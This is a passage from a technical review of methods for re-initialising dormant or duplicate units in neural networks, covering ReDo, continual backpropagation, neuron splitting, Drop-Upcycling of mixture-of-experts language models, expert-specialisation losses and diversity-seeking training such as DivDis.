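A network that trains on one task after another often becomes worse at learning new ones, even if it hasn't forgotten the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation to prevent this problem, known as loss of plasticity. The method combines gradient descent with continually re-initialising the least useful units. It scores a unit's usefulness by a running average that rises with the unit's activity and the size of its outgoing weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates loss of plasticity on a sequence of thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, and reports that continual backpropagation solved it there and in a preliminary test with reinforcement learning.

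Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler score, which compares a unit's activity with the average in its layer:

s(i) = ⟨|hᵢ|⟩ / (the average of ⟨|hₖ|⟩ over all units k in the layer),

where hᵢ is the output of unit i and ⟨ ⟩ is the average over a batch of inputs. A unit of average activity scores 1. Their method, ReDo, checks the network every 1,000 steps. It gives every unit below a threshold, usually 0.1, new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Starting the outgoing weights at random gave worse results, because it disturbs what the network already computes.

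Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on agents that learn to play 17 Atari games. These agents store their experience and can train on it more or less often between moves. Training more often should let an agent learn from less play, but performance often collapses and the number of dormant units rises. ReDo prevented the collapse. With the total number of updates held fixed, agents with ReDo did almost as well as ordinary agents while playing a quarter as much.

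Doubling or quadrupling the network's width helped only slightly, and the share of dormant units stayed about the same. ReDo at the normal width did much better than the wider networks without it. However, ReDo brought no gain on four simulated walking and running tasks, perhaps because the networks used for them were already larger than necessary.

The random control gave a very different result from RePr's. When Sokar and colleagues reset the same number of randomly chosen units, performance collapsed, as it did when they reset the most active ones. One likely reason is that they reset units every 1,000 steps, starting with 10% of them and gradually reducing the share to zero, whereas RePr replaces filters only three times and lets the others adapt first. The agents also compute their own training targets with a recent copy of the same network, so damage to the network soon spoils the targets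 too. A random control therefore needs a schedule that the network can tolerate, because otherwise almost any targeted method will look good.

Sokar and colleagues got similar results with continual backpropagation's score and ReDo's when they used both on the same schedule. Both methods are mainly useful when the task keeps changing. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the number of dormant units fell during training with fixed labels and rose only when the researchers reshuffled the labels every 20 epochs.

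Resetting weak filters can still help on a fixed task if the starting weights were unlucky. *RandomOut* describes a small version of the Inception-V3 image classifier that fails to train for 26% of random seeds. Re-initialising filters whose gradients had become very small raised its accuracy by a median of 3.3%. This fits the idea of retrying failed attempts, but the method selects filters that have little effect on the error, whether or not they duplicate other filters.

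### Why an idle unit is not a duplicate

If a layer has four units with average activities of 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the first two are exact copies, the four ReDo scores are 1.6, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. ReDo would reset the last unit and keep both copies, because they are more active than average.

Idle units and copies also get stuck for different reasons. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) analyse both in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. An idle, or frozen, unit is on a flat part of its activation function for every input, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is zero and it stops learning. Copies keep learning, but they change in the same way and so remain copies. A frozen unit therefore needs new weights to learn at all, while a copy only needs something to make it differ from its duplicate.

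Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled their width by copying every unit, and trained them for another 500 epochs. With ordinary gradient descent, the copies in a fully connected network stayed together throughout. Adam didn't separate them either. A single step with random noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them, and dropout also worked. In Vision Transformers, the copies separated after a small disturbance but didn't move far apart.

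These copies were harder to separate than those in Martinelli and colleagues' three-neuron example, where rounding errors alone were enough. That student was stuck near a point where moving the copies apart lowered the loss, so training could amplify a tiny difference. Where separation doesn't lower the loss, copies may stay together or even drift back together after a disturbance.

The analysis also shows that comparing weights can miss duplicates. Suppose A and A′ are copies in one layer. In the next layer, unit B has a weight of 2 from A and 0 from A′, while B′ has 0 from A and 2 from A′. Since A and A′ always have the same output, B and B′ do too. Yet their weights are orthogonal, so RePr's score would show no overlap between them. Joudaki and colleagues prove that only certain sums of weights have to match for duplicates to persist, so gradient descent will keep the outputs of B and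 B′ identical if the rest of the network treats each pair symmetrically. A search for duplicates should therefore compare units' outputs on real inputs as well as their weights.

Resetting idle units may reduce duplication indirectly. Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on a target that kept changing, first with ordinary gradient descent for 2.5 million examples, then with continual backpropagation, which resets idle units, for another 2.5 million. Duplicates accumulated under gradient descent, particularly in wider networks, and the loss rose. After the switch, duplicates became rarer and the loss fell. Continual backpropagation doesn't look for duplicates, so this result doesn't show that reducing duplication lowered the loss. The loss could also have fallen because fewer units were frozen.

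### Penalising similarity

Instead of replacing units, one can add a term to the loss that discourages them from being alike. Using the same product as in the overlap score, the loss becomes

task loss + λ Σ |f̂ · ĝ|, summed over pairs of different filters in the same layer,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Prakash and colleagues tried this on their three-layer network. With the best λ, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.2% to 48.3% on CIFAR-100. Replacing filters gave 76.4% and 58.2%, and adding the penalty to that gained less than half a point more.

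Geometry may explain why the penalty had so little effect. If θ is the angle between two filters, their penalty is |cos θ|, and the force pushing them apart is proportional to sin θ, which is 0.98 for filters 80° apart, 0.17 for near-copies 10° apart and zero for exact copies. The penalty therefore pushes hardest on filters that hardly overlap and barely moves duplicates, whereas replacement moves a duplicate all the way in one step.

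Penalising correlated activity instead of comparing weights hasn't worked much better. Prakash and colleagues describe its benefits in earlier work as limited, and such a penalty barely changed the redundancy in the ImageNet networks that Nanda, Speicher and colleagues studied. When a penalty does help, it may do so for reasons other than greater variety. *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (2018) points out that orthogonal weights also keep the size of activations stable from layer to layer, which makes training more efficient. This could account for part of RePr's gain, because its returning filters have orthogonal weights. Testing a version that returned them with ordinary random weights would help to settle this.

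### Splitting neurons on purpose

In *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, Liu, Wu and Wang (2019) do the opposite and create duplicates deliberately. They train a small network until it stops improving, then replace some neurons with two copies each, push the copies in opposite directions and continue training.

The method chooses which neurons to split using Q, the curvature from the earlier calculation of how a copied neuron can escape a local minimum. For each neuron, it finds the direction v in which Q is lowest. If Q(v) is negative, it splits the neuron into two equal copies and moves them apart along v.

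Liu and colleagues prove that two equal copies are always enough, and that a third would not reduce the loss further, when the copies stay close to the original and share its outgoing weight in positive proportions. They also show that the effects of splitting different neurons add up, so the method can rank all the neurons by Q(v) and split only the most promising ones.

Separating the copies in the direction that lowers the loss fastest is a more careful way to use a duplicate than randomising it. In a small test that grew a network from one neuron to eight, this method reached a lower loss than splitting random neurons in random directions, adding new neurons with random weights, or training eight neurons from scratch. That is some evidence against randomising, which I earlier expected to give a faster way out of a stuck point. But the test used a single one-dimensional function, and the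 new random neurons were added to the network instead of replacing copies.

In larger tests, splitting produced small, accurate networks. One that recognises spoken keywords reached 95.4% accuracy with about 283,000 parameters, while the best earlier design reached 94.9% with 414,000. On CIFAR-10, networks grown by splitting were more accurate than pruned networks of similar size. However, when Liu and colleagues kept only the number of filters in each layer and retrained from new random weights, the results were as good or better. Splitting may therefore have helped the CIFAR-10 networks mainly by showing where extra filters were needed, and the separating copies may not have found anything that retraining from scratch would miss.

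The method can also run out of useful splits while the loss is still high. This happens when Q is positive in every direction for every neuron. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) addresses the problem by also allowing copies with outgoing weights of opposite sign, and its method performed better than the original.

### New weights, same features

None of these methods measures whether replaced units learn a new way to solve the task. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) studies this more directly, but in separate networks trained one after another rather than in units within one network.

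The first task had two solutions by design. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. Ordinary networks used only the digit. Yunis trained a network, found the three strongest input directions in each of its weight matrices, and barred the next network from using them. If V holds these directions as columns and G is the gradient of a weight matrix, the next network trains with

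G(I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, so no update can move the weights along a barred direction. Each round adds more directions to V.

To see which half a network relied on, Yunis swapped the cars and trucks without changing the digits. At first this made almost no difference. In later rounds the swap raised the error above 60%, so these networks had learned to use the photographs. This simple test of behaviour was enough to detect a real change of strategy. The later networks also made more mistakes on ordinary test pictures, because photographs are harder to classify than digits. Making a network different can therefore make it worse, at least on the task it trained for.

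Flattening each weight matrix into a vector and requiring the vectors to be orthogonal didn't work. The vectors have so many dimensions that networks could meet this requirement without learning anything about the photographs.

The matrix version had a similar problem in larger networks. Yunis trained groups of networks on ImageNet and measured how useful their combined features were for classifying CIFAR-100. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1%, a group trained from different random starts reached 29.8%, and a group with barred directions reached 30.4%. The internal similarity between networks was about the same in the last two groups. Yunis concludes that the barred networks had very probably rediscovered the same features in rearranged form. Returning filters in RePr could also relearn old features, since they are orthogonal to the old filters only when they return.

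A penalty on the similarity of the networks' internal responses worked better, raising accuracy to 35.7%. The penalty compares which pictures each network treats as alike, so rearranging the units doesn't reduce it. But the same kind of penalty failed in small language models, where every variant did about as well as ordinary random starts or slightly worse. The networks' internal responses became less alike, but their gradients on the prediction task remained similar, which suggests that they were still using much the same strategy. Less similar internal responses are therefore not enough to show that networks have learned different strategies, because the networks may only be representing their inputs differently.

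### What a decisive experiment needs

A fair test should compare at least five conditions that reset the same number of units in each layer and use the same amount of computation, including the computation needed to find the duplicates.

| Units reset | New weights | Purpose of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Baseline |
| Duplicates | Random | The forum proposal |
| Duplicates | Copied from some other unit | Frees the same units without adding variety |
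| Random units | Random | Tests whether finding duplicates matters |
| Idle units | Random | Tests whether any unused capacity would do |

The third condition is necessary because resetting a duplicate does less damage than resetting a random unit. If the duplicate's outgoing weight is first added to its twin's, the network's output doesn't change. A random unit usually has no twin, so resetting it loses something the network was using. Resetting duplicates could therefore work better than resetting random units even if variety had no benefit. The third condition instead turns the freed unit into a copy of another unit and divides that unit's outgoing weight between them. This also leaves the output unchanged, so any remaining difference should come from the new random weights.

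RePr also trains the surviving units alone before the others return, which could itself explain some of its gain. To test this, another condition could remove the duplicates for the same period and then restore their old weights. If that gave most of the gain, most of the benefit would come from training the survivors alone. A gentler variant could reset only some of each copy's weights, as researchers have done with copied experts in larger models.

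The test also needs tasks on which success and strategy are both easy to recognise. The four clouds of points that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied would suit measuring failures, since duplicates cause many of the failures on that task. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% would take about 200 runs per condition, which requires little compute for networks of this size. The networks should vary in width.

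The task of matching characters to labels is a better choice for studying strategy, because the model learned eight versions of one method and left a known alternative unused. Even on a 2018 laptop, 1,000 runs would take about five days. After each reset, researchers could check whether the new head copies the right label or subtracts the wrong one, and whether its internal signals are interchangeable with those of the old heads. Different weights or lower overlap alone wouldn't show that the head had learned a new strategy.

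If resetting units to random weights reduced failures but the new units always settled into the old method, resetting would help training escape stuck points without widening the search. To support the forum commenter's explanation, resetting duplicates would also have to produce the unused method more often than resetting random units does, and the networks that learned it would have to do better on unseen data.

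## Mixture-of-experts models that start from identical copies

Randomising duplicates requires finding them first, which is hard in an ordinary network. Engineers build some large language models by copying some of a trained model's blocks several times and continuing training, hoping that the copies will learn different things. They know where every duplicate is in these models, so they can randomise the copies and see whether the model improves. They have done this in models with billions of parameters, far larger than the networks in the earlier tests.

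### Experts and routers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, several parallel blocks of neurons, called experts, take the place of one. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best few, often two. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for hidden state x, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where the routing weights gᵢ(x) add up to 1. The other experts do nothing for that token, so a model can have many parameters and still be cheap to run. One of the models discussed below has 8.9 billion parameters but uses only 2.6 billion of them on any one token.

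*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) proposed building mixture-of-experts models from trained "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Each expert starts as an exact copy of the block it replaces, and only the router starts with random weights. After extra training that used about 60% of the original training computation, an upcycled T5 Base language model scored 79.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. The dense model scored 77.1 after similar extra training. Identical experts would do roughly the same job as a single block, so the gain suggests that the copies had diverged.

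A mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch with the same extra computation scored only 74.5, but it was improving faster and caught up after about 120% of the dense model's original budget. Komatsuzaki and colleagues attribute the faster progress partly to a higher learning rate and partly to experts that could develop independently from the start.

### Why copies separate slowly

While the experts are identical, the router's choice between them does not affect the output. If a token x goes to two experts with weights g and 1 − g, the output changes with g at the rate E₁(x) − E₂(x). This difference is zero for exact copies, so the task loss gives the router no gradient towards either expert. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses a model with two experts and finds the same symmetry. Small random differences break this symmetry, and the router can then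 begin to learn which inputs suit which expert.

The experts can separate before the router learns anything, because its random weights already send them different tokens. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which describes a family of multilingual models, attributes poor specialisation to identical copies having no initial differences in their gradients. Strictly, that is true only if the copies receive the same tokens with the same weights. But the gradients can still be very similar. Suppose each token's gradient consists of a common part of length m and a token-specific part of typical length s, and each expert receives T tokens at random. The cosine similarity of two experts' average gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, is about

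1 / (1 + s²/(m²T)).

If s is 100 times m, the similarity is 0.09 with 1,000 tokens per expert and 0.99 with a million. Each expert received about a million tokens per update in the larger experiments below. Averaging over a batch that large removes most of the random differences between copies, so they can specialise only if the router keeps sending them different kinds of token.

In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) upcycled two models with 8 billion parameters each, trained them on legal and biomedical text, and measured how far the copies separated. With ordinary training, the total weight changes of the legal and biomedical experts had a cosine similarity of 0.37 in one model and 0.31 in the other. When each expert trained only on its own subject, the similarity was below 0.01. Copies that start with identical weights can therefore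 separate if they train on different data.

Low similarity between experts does not by itself improve performance. In the Llama model, experts that started from random weights also had a similarity below 0.01, but they averaged 50.4% on biomedical tasks. Ordinary copies averaged 51.0%, and copies trained on separate subjects averaged 68.4%. The original model scored 66.2%, so much of the difference comes from Cao and colleagues' method of freezing most of the model, which protected what it already knew. In a closer comparison, a model with the same freezing but with both new experts updated on both subjects scored 62.3%. Updating the experts separately therefore helped, though perhaps partly by stopping one subject from overwriting the other.

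The router can also limit a model's performance. *Router Upcycling* (2025) changed the routing mechanism and raised the average score by 2.05 points over plain upcycling.

### Redrawing half of each copy

In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) randomised part of every expert before continuing training. Each neuron in these experts has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. For each expert, the method picks a share r of the neurons at random and redraws all three sets, so each neuron is either intact or entirely new. The new weights are drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights they replace. Unlike ReDo, which sets the outgoing weights of reset units to zero, Drop-Upcycling changes the layer's output immediately.

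Each expert loses a different random set of neurons, so together the experts keep much more of the original block than any one of them does. The expected shares below are for eight experts, two of which process each token.

| Share redrawn in each expert | Original neurons kept by both of a token's experts | Original neurons kept by at least one of the two | Original neurons missing from all eight experts |
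|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99% | almost none |
| 25% | 56% | 94% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 6% | 44% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nakamura and colleagues tried shares of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in two sizes of model, training each for 150 billion tokens. A share of 50% gave the best loss and task scores in both sizes. Shares of 10% and 25% looked promising early but fell behind later, while 75% and 100% lost too much of what the dense model had learned. The table suggests why a middle share works best. At 50%, a token's two experts have only a quarter of the original neurons in common, but three-quarters remain in at least one of them. At 75%, more than half are missing from both.

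The best share of new neurons probably depends on how long training continues, since inherited knowledge helps immediately while new neurons need time to become useful. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found the same trade-off when they gave every expert random weights. These experts did worse than copies after a little training but eventually matched them with more.

### Results after 500 billion tokens

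For the main comparison, Nakamura and colleagues used dense models trained on a trillion tokens of mostly English, Japanese and code, and trained the mixture-of-experts models on another 500 billion. The scores are averages over 12 tasks in English and Japanese.

| Starting point | Eight experts from a 152-million-parameter model | Eight experts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model before upcycling | 13.3 | 32.5 |
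| Mixture of experts from scratch | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with all neurons redrawn | 18.9 | 38.9 |
| Copies with half the neurons redrawn | 19.7 | 40.3 |

Redrawing half the neurons raised the score over plain upcycling by 1.8 points in the smaller model and 2.9 in the larger. Even redrawing all of them beat keeping exact copies, although it discards what the copied blocks had learned and keeps only the rest of the dense model. This is strong evidence that exact duplication hurts performance. The scores have no error bars, but the ranking of exact copies, full redrawing and half redrawing is the same at both sizes.

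Noise helped here, but Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise had almost no effect and a lot did harm. The two experiments differ in the amount of noise, the type of routing and the length of training, so it's hard to know which of these explains the different results.

Another method in the comparison, Branch-Train-Mix, gives experts different knowledge instead of random weights. It trains three copies of the dense model separately on Japanese, English and code, then builds the experts from these and the original. It scored 18.5 and 38.6, both lower than redrawing half the neurons, despite 300 billion extra tokens of training. However, Nakamura and colleagues filled eight expert places with only four models, using each twice, so every expert still had an exact duplicate. This weakens the result as evidence against starting experts with different knowledge.

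The comparison with training from scratch leaves out the computation used to train the dense model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, that was more than the mixture-of-experts training itself used. The largest model, which started from a dense model with 3.7 billion parameters, scored 44.4. That is almost the same as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, using about a quarter of the computation, or closer to 63% if we include training the dense starting model. Upcycling still did better than continuing to train the 3.7-billion-parameter model, which took more computation in total and reached only 41.1. But there was no run with exact copies at this size, so we can't tell how much the random weights contributed.

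In the long run, plain upcycling progressed more slowly than training from scratch, while the version with half the neurons redrawn progressed about as fast as training from scratch and stayed ahead of it. Its lead widened after 400 billion tokens, which Nakamura and colleagues suspect was partly an effect of the learning-rate schedule. It could still lose the lead with much more training. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the dense and later training data interact in a way that makes upcycling less efficient at large budgets. *OLMoE* (2024) suggests that this may be because a well-trained dense model's weights are already so well tuned that they leave little room to explore. OLMoE's developers chose to train from scratch.

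The comparison lacks an important control. Redrawing neurons makes the experts differ, but it also moves every expert away from the dense model's solution, which might help by itself. A control could redraw the same half of the neurons in all eight experts, with the same new weights. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the new weights, not from differences between the experts.

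### Balanced use is not difference

A router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so engineers usually add a balancing loss. A common version is proportional to

Σ fⱼpⱼ, summed over the experts,

where fⱼ is the share of tokens that go to expert j and pⱼ is its average routing score. With eight experts and one chosen per token, this sum is 1 if a single expert gets everything and 1/8 if all are used equally. The formula doesn't contain the experts' weights, so eight exact copies can achieve a perfect score.

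When Nakamura and colleagues applied the balancing loss to the whole model at once, plain upcycling used the same two experts for everything and left most of the others idle. When they applied it to each layer separately, the router used all the experts almost equally in every layer except the last. Yet this more balanced use barely changed the training loss over 40 billion tokens. That would be expected if the experts were still much alike, since it wouldn't matter which ones the router chose.

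In models with half the neurons redrawn, however, some experts received mainly Japanese text and others English or code, under both kinds of balancing. This is the main evidence that the experts had specialised, but it measures the router's choices, not what the experts compute. A router could send Japanese to one expert and English to an identical one. A more direct test would be to send Japanese tokens to the English expert and measure how much the loss rises.

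Balancing can also make experts more alike by sending them tokens that suit another expert better. It affects the router too, which stores one vector per expert and compares each token with these vectors. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) describes how the balancing loss moves all the vectors along the same token's direction, which can make them more similar over time. Balance and specialisation are compatible in principle. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that a perfectly balanced assignment can exist for strongly separated experts when each token goes to only one expert, but the proof doesn't show that training will find it.

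### Losses that push experts apart

Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, penalised similar weights to keep experts different in a language model with about 130 million parameters, and found no reliable benefit. On a collection of simple stories, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.94 to 6.00. The experts' weights were almost orthogonal even without the penalty, but the outputs of two experts on the same token had an average squared cosine of 0.57, which the penalty barely changed.

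Comparing flattened weights can mislead here, as it can with the networks Yunis trained. Shuffling an expert's neurons while keeping each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together doesn't change what the expert computes, but it makes the flattened weights nearly orthogonal to the original ones. Kim's penalty was also meant to reduce the overlap between weights but increased it, by up to 114% in the main comparison. The experiment is therefore better evidence that weight overlap is a poor measure than that penalties in general don't work.

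Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, penalise similar outputs instead. If oⱼ and oₖ are the outputs of two experts chosen for the same token, and θ is the angle between them, their loss is essentially

Σ |oⱼ|² cos²θ, summed over tokens and pairs of chosen experts.

This is the squared length of one output's projection onto the other, which is zero if the outputs are orthogonal. A second term pushes the router towards more varied scores.

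Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three existing mixture-of-experts models on 11 benchmarks, with 6,000 examples for each. Their method scored highest in 29 of the 33 comparisons with four other training methods. Compared with the usual balancing loss, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 15.7% to 35.0% in the weakest model and from 82.3% to 87.6% in the strongest. It also reduced overlap between experts by up to 45% while keeping their workloads as balanced as before.

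Some of the gain may come from undoing harm that the balancing loss causes. Removing that loss also improved the scores, but the experts were used much less evenly. Like the penalty on overlapping filters, the loss wouldn't separate exact copies in upcycled models. The models in this study already had distinct experts, but copies would first need some other source of difference, such as redrawn weights.

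Comparing outputs on every token also takes a lot of compute, which mostly restricts such methods to fine-tuning, according to *Function Over Form* (2026). Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, found a method that needs less compute and adds less than 1% to training time. They use each expert's router vector to represent the tokens that expert receives, and feed every vector, with a little noise, to all the experts. The loss adds a penalty when an expert responds more strongly to another expert's vector than to its own, or when a vector gets a stronger response from another expert than from its own.

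This also worked in pre-training. In a model with 15 billion parameters, scores rose from 42.0 to 44.2 on AGI-Eval, a set of exam questions, and from 47.2 to 49.1 on TriviaQA, with smaller gains in mathematics. Balance hardly changed. But Lv and colleagues report a trade-off between specialisation and performance, so making experts more specialised doesn't always help.

### Keeping common knowledge in a shared expert

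Experts need some of the same knowledge, such as basic grammar. If each one stores its own copy, they remain partly redundant however well they specialise. In 2024, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed shared experts in DeepSeekMoE. A shared expert processes every token, and its output is added to that of the experts the router chooses:

y = E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x).

The shared expert can hold the common knowledge once, so the other experts can differ. In an upcycled model, it can also preserve the original block while engineers randomise the other experts. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) keeps an unchanged copy of the block as the shared expert and redraws 55% of the weights in each of the others. It selects these weights individually, so almost every neuron loses some of its original weights, whereas Drop-Upcycling leaves half the neurons intact.

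*SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on speech translation with only 6,900 hours of training data. The method splits one of the original block's weight matrices into four parts and gives each part to two of the eight routed experts, scaled to a thousandth of the original matrix's magnitude. The layer therefore starts almost identical to the original block, with small, structured differences between most of the experts. The table shows how far each model's predictions had moved from the original's before training, how much the experts differed, and the translation quality after training.

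| Method | Change in predictions before training | Difference between experts | Translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0 | – | 19.7 |
| Exact copies | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.2 |
| Copies with noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.4 |
| Copies with neurons redrawn | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.9 |
| Small structured differences | 0.12 | 88% | 22.2 |

Redrawing neurons once again outperformed copying them exactly, but neither method matched the dense model. There may have been too little data for the new neurons to make up for the knowledge lost with the old ones.

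But the comparison probably exaggerates the new method's advantage. Every model in it had a shared expert that started as a copy of the original block. When the routed experts are also exact copies, their weighted outputs add up to the original output, and the shared expert adds it again. The layer then starts with twice its normal output, which would explain why exact copies changed the model's predictions at all. Shan and colleagues' method avoids the doubling because its routed experts start out tiny. A fairer test would halve the copies' outputs first.

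Drop-Upcycling may also need changes for models that use many small experts instead of a few large ones. Nakamura and colleagues describe a version for these models but don't test it, and *DivMoE* (2026) reports that it collapses.

### Copies that training didn't make

The results with half the neurons redrawn are the best large-scale support so far for the forum proposal. They come from models with up to 8.9 billion parameters in which the only planned difference was how the experts started. But randomising was unusually safe here, because even with 50% of each expert's neurons redrawn, about 99.6% of the original neurons survived in at least one of the eight experts. An ordinary network may not have other copies of the neurons it loses.

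The experiment shows that exact copies waste some of the new capacity and that random differences help a second stage of training use it. But the engineers added and randomised the copies after the dense model had learned its task, so the experiment can't show whether duplicates inside that model had helped or hindered its original training.

The experts also may not represent competing hypotheses. An expert for Japanese and an expert for code handle different tokens, but both could use the same general method. The forum commenter describes different circuits working on the same problem, with training keeping the better one. To look for that in a mixture-of-experts model, researchers would have to send the same tokens to different experts and compare how they reach the answer.

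Duplicates that arise during training would make a better test than the identical copies in Drop-Upcycling. Kim cites earlier work that found up to 99% similarity between experts' representations, even in models that perform well. Partway through training such a model, researchers could randomly reinitialise half the neurons in one expert of each very similar pair, and do the same to randomly chosen experts as a control. Drop-Upcycling doesn't allow this control because all its experts start as duplicates.

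## Training several hypotheses that must disagree

Mixture-of-experts models can't show whether a network tries several rules for the same problem. To test this, researchers need data that at least two rules fit equally well. Suppose every training picture shows either a red circle, labelled A, or a blue square, labelled B. A network can learn that red things are A or that circles are A, and either rule gets every training example right. The rules give different answers only for red squares and blue circles, which the training data doesn't contain, so more pictures of the same two kinds won't separate them.

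Real data can have the same gap. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain fitted. A network can learn to spot the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and then does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

### 160 networks that learned one rule

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built collages of four images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Any one of the four is enough to give the label, so a network could learn four different correct rules. To see which image a network relied on, they randomised the other three and measured its accuracy.

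They trained five sets of 32 networks from different seeds, and all 160 networks used the digit and ignored everything else. If each run had a 1 in 50 chance of learning another rule, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 160 would do so. The other rules are learnable, though. The same kind of network reached 89.7% when only the house number was informative.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same behaviour in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, trained with several optimisers. Scrambling the simplest clue reduced the networks' performance to chance, while scrambling all the others did not lower it. Adding more of the complex clues didn't help. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias precisely and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

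A linear model shows part of the reason. Suppose its output is uc + vs, where colour c is +3 or −3 and shape s is +1 or −1. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes u three times as fast as v, because both updates depend on the same error but colour's input is three times as large. Colour therefore contributes nine times as much to the output as shape does, and the model's output follows colour rather than shape on every red square and blue circle. Once colour has reduced the error, little error remains to increase v. In deeper networks, where early growth is closer to exponential, an early lead should matter even more.

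This suggests that randomising weights alone is unlikely to help. New random weights would be trained on the same data, with the same easy clue and less error left to learn from. They would probably relearn the easy rule or contribute very little.

### Penalising shared clues

Teney and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes models towards different clues. For each training example, they compute how strongly a model's top score responds to each input feature. This list of responses is the model's input gradient. The penalty is proportional to

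Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ, summed over training examples and pairs of models,

where ∇gᵢ is the input gradient of model i. If the only features are colour and shape, two colour models might have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0), whose product is 1. A colour model and a shape model would have (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose product is 0.

The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each group on each clue. Guessing would give 50%.

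| Group | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, ordinary training | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Training data with only this clue informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

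Eight models trained with the penalty found rules that 160 ordinary models had missed. Most models specialised in one block, so this is a real change of strategy, and the behavioural test confirms it.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. In a test of recognising activities against unfamiliar backgrounds, the accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1% with the alignment penalty. But a standard penalty on large input gradients, which doesn't penalise similarity between models, reached 67.0%. The alignment penalty can also shrink gradients, so the small gain may have little to do with differences between the models.

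### Disagreeing on unlabelled pictures

Lee and colleagues use extra pictures without labels, in which the clues don't always coincide. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to get the labelled pictures right, while the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures have to be statistically independent. The full loss is

Σᵢ Eᵢ + λ₁ Σ Iᵢⱼ + λ₂ Σᵢ Kᵢ,

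with the middle sum over pairs of different heads. Its three parts are:

- Eᵢ, the average of −log(the probability head i gives the right label) over the labelled pictures;
- Iᵢⱼ = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b))], summed over all pairs of answers a and b;
- Kᵢ = Σ pᵢ(a) log[pᵢ(a) / q(a)], summed over all answers a.

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures for which head i gives answer a and head j gives answer b, pᵢ(a) is the share for which head i gives answer a, and q(a) is the expected share with label a. The λs weight the last two terms. Iᵢⱼ is the mutual information between two heads, which is zero if one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Kᵢ is included because a head that gives answer A for every unlabelled picture would also be independent of all the others.

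Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, and the first head uses colour. The second head must label red circles A and blue squares B, which leaves four possible rules for labelling red squares and blue circles.

| Second head's rule | Red squares | Blue circles | Mutual information with the colour head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | A | B | 0.69 |
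| Shape | B | A | 0 |
| All mixed pictures are A | A | A | 0.22 |
| All mixed pictures are B | B | B | 0.22 |

All four rules fit the labelled pictures perfectly, and the shape rule has the lowest loss. Training heads only to give different answers would be riskier, because a head could disagree with the colour head on every unlabelled picture by reversing its answers, and it would still be using colour. Its mutual information with the colour head is 0.69, so DivDis penalises it as heavily as an exact copy.

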